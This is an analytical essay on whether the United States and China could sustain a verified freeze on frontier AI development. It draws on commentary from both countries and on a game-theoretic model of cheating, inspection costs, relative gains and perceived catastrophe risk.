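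Some of these reasons are much weaker under a freeze. Companies in a close race skip precautions because a competitor might overtake them, but under a verified ceiling no competitor can release anything more capable. A large lead may help the United States bring China into negotiations, but that only justifies having the lead before signing. The argument about who sets the rules still applies, particularly if the freeze ends.

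Amodei, who heads Anthropic, treats the lead partly as time in which to be careful. In his September essay, he argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, and that pacing could provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The plan also relies on slowing China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". A wider lead would let American companies slow down for longer before a Chinese one caught up. Under a mutual freeze, the United States could stop without being overtaken, so it would have little need for the lead as time to be careful and would keep it only as insurance against Chinese cheating.

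Amodei's view of a pause depends on who else pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On December 7, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) covered the same statement. The two positions can be partly reconciled, since a country that has verifiably stopped can't build powerful AI first. But Amodei also opposed a pause in November because of AI's benefits, and a global freeze would delay those too.

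President Trump has valued the lead more highly than anyone at Anthropic has. In September he dismissed the calls to slow down, saying that the United States was ahead, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI wins" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). A president who believes this would find a common ceiling very hard to accept.

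In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. These are the right questions about a freeze, because a ceiling limits the size of the lead and rules out the breakthrough that would most obviously turn it into domination.

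### How Chinese commentators read the slowdown

Chinese state media treated Amodei's September essay as an attempt at containment. An editorial in Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told Global Times that the essay contradicts itself, because Amodei admits that pacing needs China's cooperation while asking for limits on China's chips and models to widen the American lead.

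The telecom expert Ma Jihua, quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), gave a simpler explanation, that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Ma doubted that any American company would slow down. In May, *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026) had responded similarly to the proposed lead of 12 to 24 months.

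The government itself was milder. Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On September 9, three days before the essay appeared, China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry was responding to American accusations about distillation and objecting to American restrictions on Chinese companies, not commenting on a mutual slowdown.

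Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes an August post that set terms for talks, published on a social media account that often signals official Chinese thinking. According to the post, the United States must first prove that its own companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, and all participants should jointly draw a clear line between real security threats and mere competition. Under that principle, China could accept a ceiling as a safety measure but reject a frozen gap as a competitive tactic.

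Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other can't cut it off from a technology it needs. If the United States wants cooperation on safety while it restricts China's access to advanced computing, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

These commentaries show that China would judge a freeze together with the export controls around it. A treaty that applied equally to both countries' models could still look like containment if the controls stayed in place. The commentaries don't prove that China would refuse a freeze, because none of the commentators was responding to a draft treaty, and state media would probably criticize an American proposal that included chip controls whatever the government privately thought about a ceiling.

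### Each side's skeptics think the other would win

Some American critics think almost the reverse, that limits on AI would mainly help China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, say that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey. They add that China is behind in models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. They want the United States to deny China the technology and move as fast as it can.

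The Chinese commentators and the American critics are describing different agreements. The Chinese commentators picture a slowdown in which the United States keeps its chip controls and so widens the gap, while Dodge and Hochberg picture one in which China evades the limits and so closes it. Neither description fits a freeze that inspectors could verify in both countries. If they could count chips and check large training runs equally well on both sides, Dodge and Hochberg's first reason would be much weaker, but their second would still apply to a common ceiling, under which China could catch up legally.

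In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the open research and common ceiling that would attract China to Plan A are also the concessions most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to China like "technologically enforced containment". Better inspections can't solve this dilemma, because they only show whether each side is keeping to terms that both have already accepted.

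Friedman also points out that Plan A puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%, equivalent to a steady risk of a little over 6% a year. This makes the American concessions look riskier, since the United States couldn't take back algorithms it had already published. China would still have them even if the agreement failed in its third year. Friedman would rather begin with narrow commitments and reversible concessions, such as a conditional easing of export controls.

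*How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the judgment that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The subtitle suggests that the United States would hold back in return for Chinese restraint. The threat is meant to make refusing a deal less attractive. China has little reason to stop racing if it expects to keep catching up, but it might accept a freeze, especially one that offered it parity, if it expected to fall further behind. The threat could also backfire by confirming China's suspicion that the whole project is meant to contain it.

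### A game with assumed payoffs

Gan models how much the division of power matters. In the model, two governments have agreed to pause for 36 months with the gap between them frozen. At each review date, each decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. Gan invented the payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the choice of the two most important ones, the value of survival and the value of control.

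In the main example, each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. If both pause or both advance, they share control equally, which is worth 2 to each. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs for the other outcomes are calculated in the same way.

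| What happens | Payoff to the government |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival never answers | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better by pausing together than by racing, but without inspections each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If inspectors catch one government cheating in time, the other restarts and both end up racing.

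Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%. Its expected payoff is then 2.5 (a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2), the same as for cooperating. A government won't spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed prices, 1.5 pays for inspections that would catch a cheat after 18 months on average. These inspections take 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of catching a cheat, a period Gan calls the critical window.

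The agreement holds as long as a cheating follower would need more than 6.89 months to catch up. In the main example, catching up would take a year at the start. That time shrinks as both countries add chips, reaching 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than cooperation is worth. Even before then, the agreement is only one possible outcome, because each government will still race if it expects the other to.

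Deterrence in this game is fairly weak. A government is deterred from cheating even though it would get away with it 68% of the time. To have a 90% chance of catching a cheat within the first year's 12-month window, the two governments would need about three and a half times as much inspection as either would pay for.

### What if control were split 60:40?

An even split seems generous to a follower with worse models and fewer chips. Gan also calculates the payoffs if the leader holds 60% of strategic control and the follower 40%, with everything else unchanged. The follower's payoff from cooperating falls to 0.9 × (1 + 1.6) − 0.2 = 2.14, and its payoff from racing falls to 0.76. A successful secret advance still yields 3.2, because it would give the follower full control.

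The follower now has more to gain from cheating and less to gain from the agreement. Deterring it takes a 43% chance of detection instead of 32%, and it will spend only 1.38 on inspections. The critical window is then

ln[(3.2 − 0.76)/(2.14 − 0.76)] ÷ (1.38/27) = 11.15 months,

where 27 is the assumed price of inspection. This matches the figure in Gan's paper. The follower's catch-up time falls below 11.15 months early in the pause, so the agreement lasts only until month 2.9. At a split of about 62:38, it could not start at all.

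Gan assumes that each government would have the same share of control under the agreement as in a race. The shares could easily differ, since a freeze might give China a smaller or larger share than it expected to win by racing. The paper doesn't cover such cases, but the last two rows of the table apply Gan's formula to them.

| Follower's share in a race | Follower's share under the freeze | Critical window | Agreement lasts until |
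|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| 40% | 40% | 11.2 months | Month 2.9 |
| 50% | 40% | 15.6 months | It can't start |
| 40% | 50% | 7.2 months | About month 17 |

The third row is the closest to the Chinese objection. If China expects to draw level by racing, it loses by accepting a freeze that holds it at 40%, and no feasible amount of inspection makes up for that loss. Chinese confidence about catching up makes this case more likely. Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and a government that believed this figure would see little reason to stop before it had closed the gap.

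In the second row, by contrast, the follower is just as far behind but still signs, because racing would also leave it at 40% and be much more dangerous. The claim that China will never accept second place therefore depends on what China thinks it would get by refusing. In the fourth row, the United States would win more by racing but agrees to share equally, and the agreement lasts almost as long as in the main example. Salib and Goldstein's threat would need to produce roughly this outcome.

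Other assumptions matter as much as the split. If a country needed one month to restart its own program after catching the other side cheating, the 60:40 agreement could not start. If inspections cost half as much, the 60:40 agreement would last until about month 25, longer than the 50:50 agreement lasts at the original cost. With a stronger follower, at 42% of the leader's research pace (closer to China's position than the 13% in Gan's main example), the 50:50 agreement would last only until month 2.5 and the 60:40 agreement would never work.

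The exact months in the game are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last, because nobody knows how much either government would give up for control or for survival. The game does show that a freeze is harder to enforce when the lead is more valuable, because a follower that gets less from the agreement has more reason to cheat.

### When do states care about the gap?

Gan's governments care about their own payoffs, though one part of those payoffs is a share of control that the other side can't also have. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether states also care how much their rivals gain. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that they do, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed this in a formula,

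U = V − k(W − V),

where V is a state's own payoff, W is its partner's payoff and k measures how much the state minds the difference. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own gains. Grieco expected k to be larger between long-standing rivals than between allies, and larger in security than in trade. An AI freeze between the United States and China would score high on both counts.

When Grieco's formula is put into Gan's game, the follower in the 60:40 case prefers cooperation to a race unless k is above 5.75, so envy of the leader's larger share rarely makes it refuse. Cheating becomes much more tempting, though, because a successful secret advance leaves the rival far behind. Even with an equal split, a k of 0.1 shortens the agreement from 18.9 months to about 11, a k of 0.25 shortens it to less than two months, and a k of 0.5 rules it out. The calculation partly double-counts rivalry,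 since strategic control is already something one side wins at the other's expense. It still suggests that a government's concern about gaps threatens a freeze more by tempting it to cheat than by making it refuse to join.

Robert Powell replied to Grieco in 1991 that a state doesn't need to care about gaps for their own sake. In his model, states want only to do well themselves, but they worry about a partner's larger gains when the partner could use those gains to attack them. If an attacker would always lose more from fighting than it gained, states can accept unequal gains. Under Powell's argument, whether unequal gains from an AI freeze matter depends on whether the leader could turn its lead into military force.

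Nuclear weapons make a major war extremely destructive, and a lead of a few months in AI models probably couldn't remove a rival's ability to retaliate. Both governments should then care mostly about their own safety and prosperity, at least under a low or present-level ceiling. China has more reason to worry about an American advantage in hacking and espionage, which are cheap and which governments already do every day. An expert-level ceiling would raise similar worries about weapons.

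Duncan Snidal raised another objection in the same year, arguing that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two states, because each one's loss is then the other's gain. With more states, a deal that helps a rival slightly more can still leave both partners better off compared with everyone else. A freeze between only the United States and China is therefore close to the worst case. Including Britain, Japan, India and others might make an uneven deal easier to accept, although it would also give inspectors more countries to watch.

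Dodge and Hochberg think China will join an AI agreement only if its leaders believe the agreement gives them a comparative advantage. If the US government thought the same way, the two could agree only when one of them had misjudged the deal, because they can't both gain an advantage over each other. The Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi makes nearly the same complaint about the United States, telling Qi that Americans assume anyone who gets ahead will push them down.

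If an uncontrolled AI would kill people in both countries, lowering that risk benefits both, and neither can use that benefit against the other. A government cares least about relative gains when it thinks the danger is real and the lead is small.

### What could bring the two sides closer?

Under a low ceiling, a lead is worth less, and a country that cheated would need to advance much further before it could dominate anyone. In Gan's game, this means a lower value of control. With an even split, reducing that value from 4 to 3 makes the agreement last until about month 30, while raising it to 5 makes the agreement end around month 14. At a value of 2, a secret advance gains a government no more than cooperating, so the two governments wouldn't need inspections to deter it. A low ceiling also makes both countries give up more of AI's benefits, which Amodei and others would consider a large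 loss.

A right to catch up would answer the main Chinese objection, but closing the gap would remove the time to respond that the leader's margin had provided. For rivals at the same level, Gan asks how large a secret lead must be to be decisive. If six months' progress is enough, no agreement between equals can start. If it takes 12 months' progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If it takes 18 months' progress, the agreement lasts until month 22.8.

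One compromise would be to let China catch up in stages, each following a period of successful inspections. The United States would give up its lead only as it learned to trust the inspectors, and China would have a written date for parity, which the Washington Treaty never gave Japan. The plan would also fit Friedman's preference for reversible steps, as long as the United States could stop the next stage if China cheated.

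The two governments could also freeze the gap in models and share what the models produce. The fourth row of the 60:40 table can represent this arrangement, since the follower gets half of the benefits even though it would do worse in a race. Sharing new medicines would be fairly easy. Giving Chinese companies access to American models would be more valuable but less reassuring, because the United States could switch the access off. If Lee is right that both governments fear such chokepoints, China would probably want things it could keep, such as chips, which American critics least want to sell.

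Safety research is easier to share because it doesn't directly help either side get ahead. In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 if both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it. The risk during the pause is then lower, so both countries have more to lose by breaking the agreement.

Each government's estimate of the risk of catastrophe may matter more than any of these terms. The next table keeps Gan's even split and changes only the risk that both governments see in a race. The 40% row is Gan's main example, and the other rows are new calculations with the same formula.

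| Risk of catastrophe if both race | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|
| 20% | It can't start |
| 30% | About month 6 |
| 40% | Month 18.9 |
| 50% | About month 28 |

If the perceived risk falls from 40% to 20%, the two sides no longer reach an agreement, even though neither is ahead in its share of control. The agreement would also fail if only one government held the lower estimate, because both must pay for inspections. American and Chinese officials could therefore blame the treaty's terms for a failure caused by their disagreement about the danger of AI.

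China has shown some signs of concern about AI. ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for a system to manage AI security risks. The United States has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China is far less likely to accept agreements that constrain its AI development. It notes that American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis. Within nine months of that crisis, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, but Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare over AI.

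Greater fear of a race doesn't always make a freeze easier to sustain. If both governments put the chance that a race ends in catastrophe above about 53%, each would rather let the other cheat than restart and make a catastrophe more likely. Each would know this about the other, so neither would believe the threat to restart, which is what deters cheating. Gan finds this problem when the game uses the much higher risks from the scenario it is based on, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. For the first six months, the two governments would need some other reason not to cheat.
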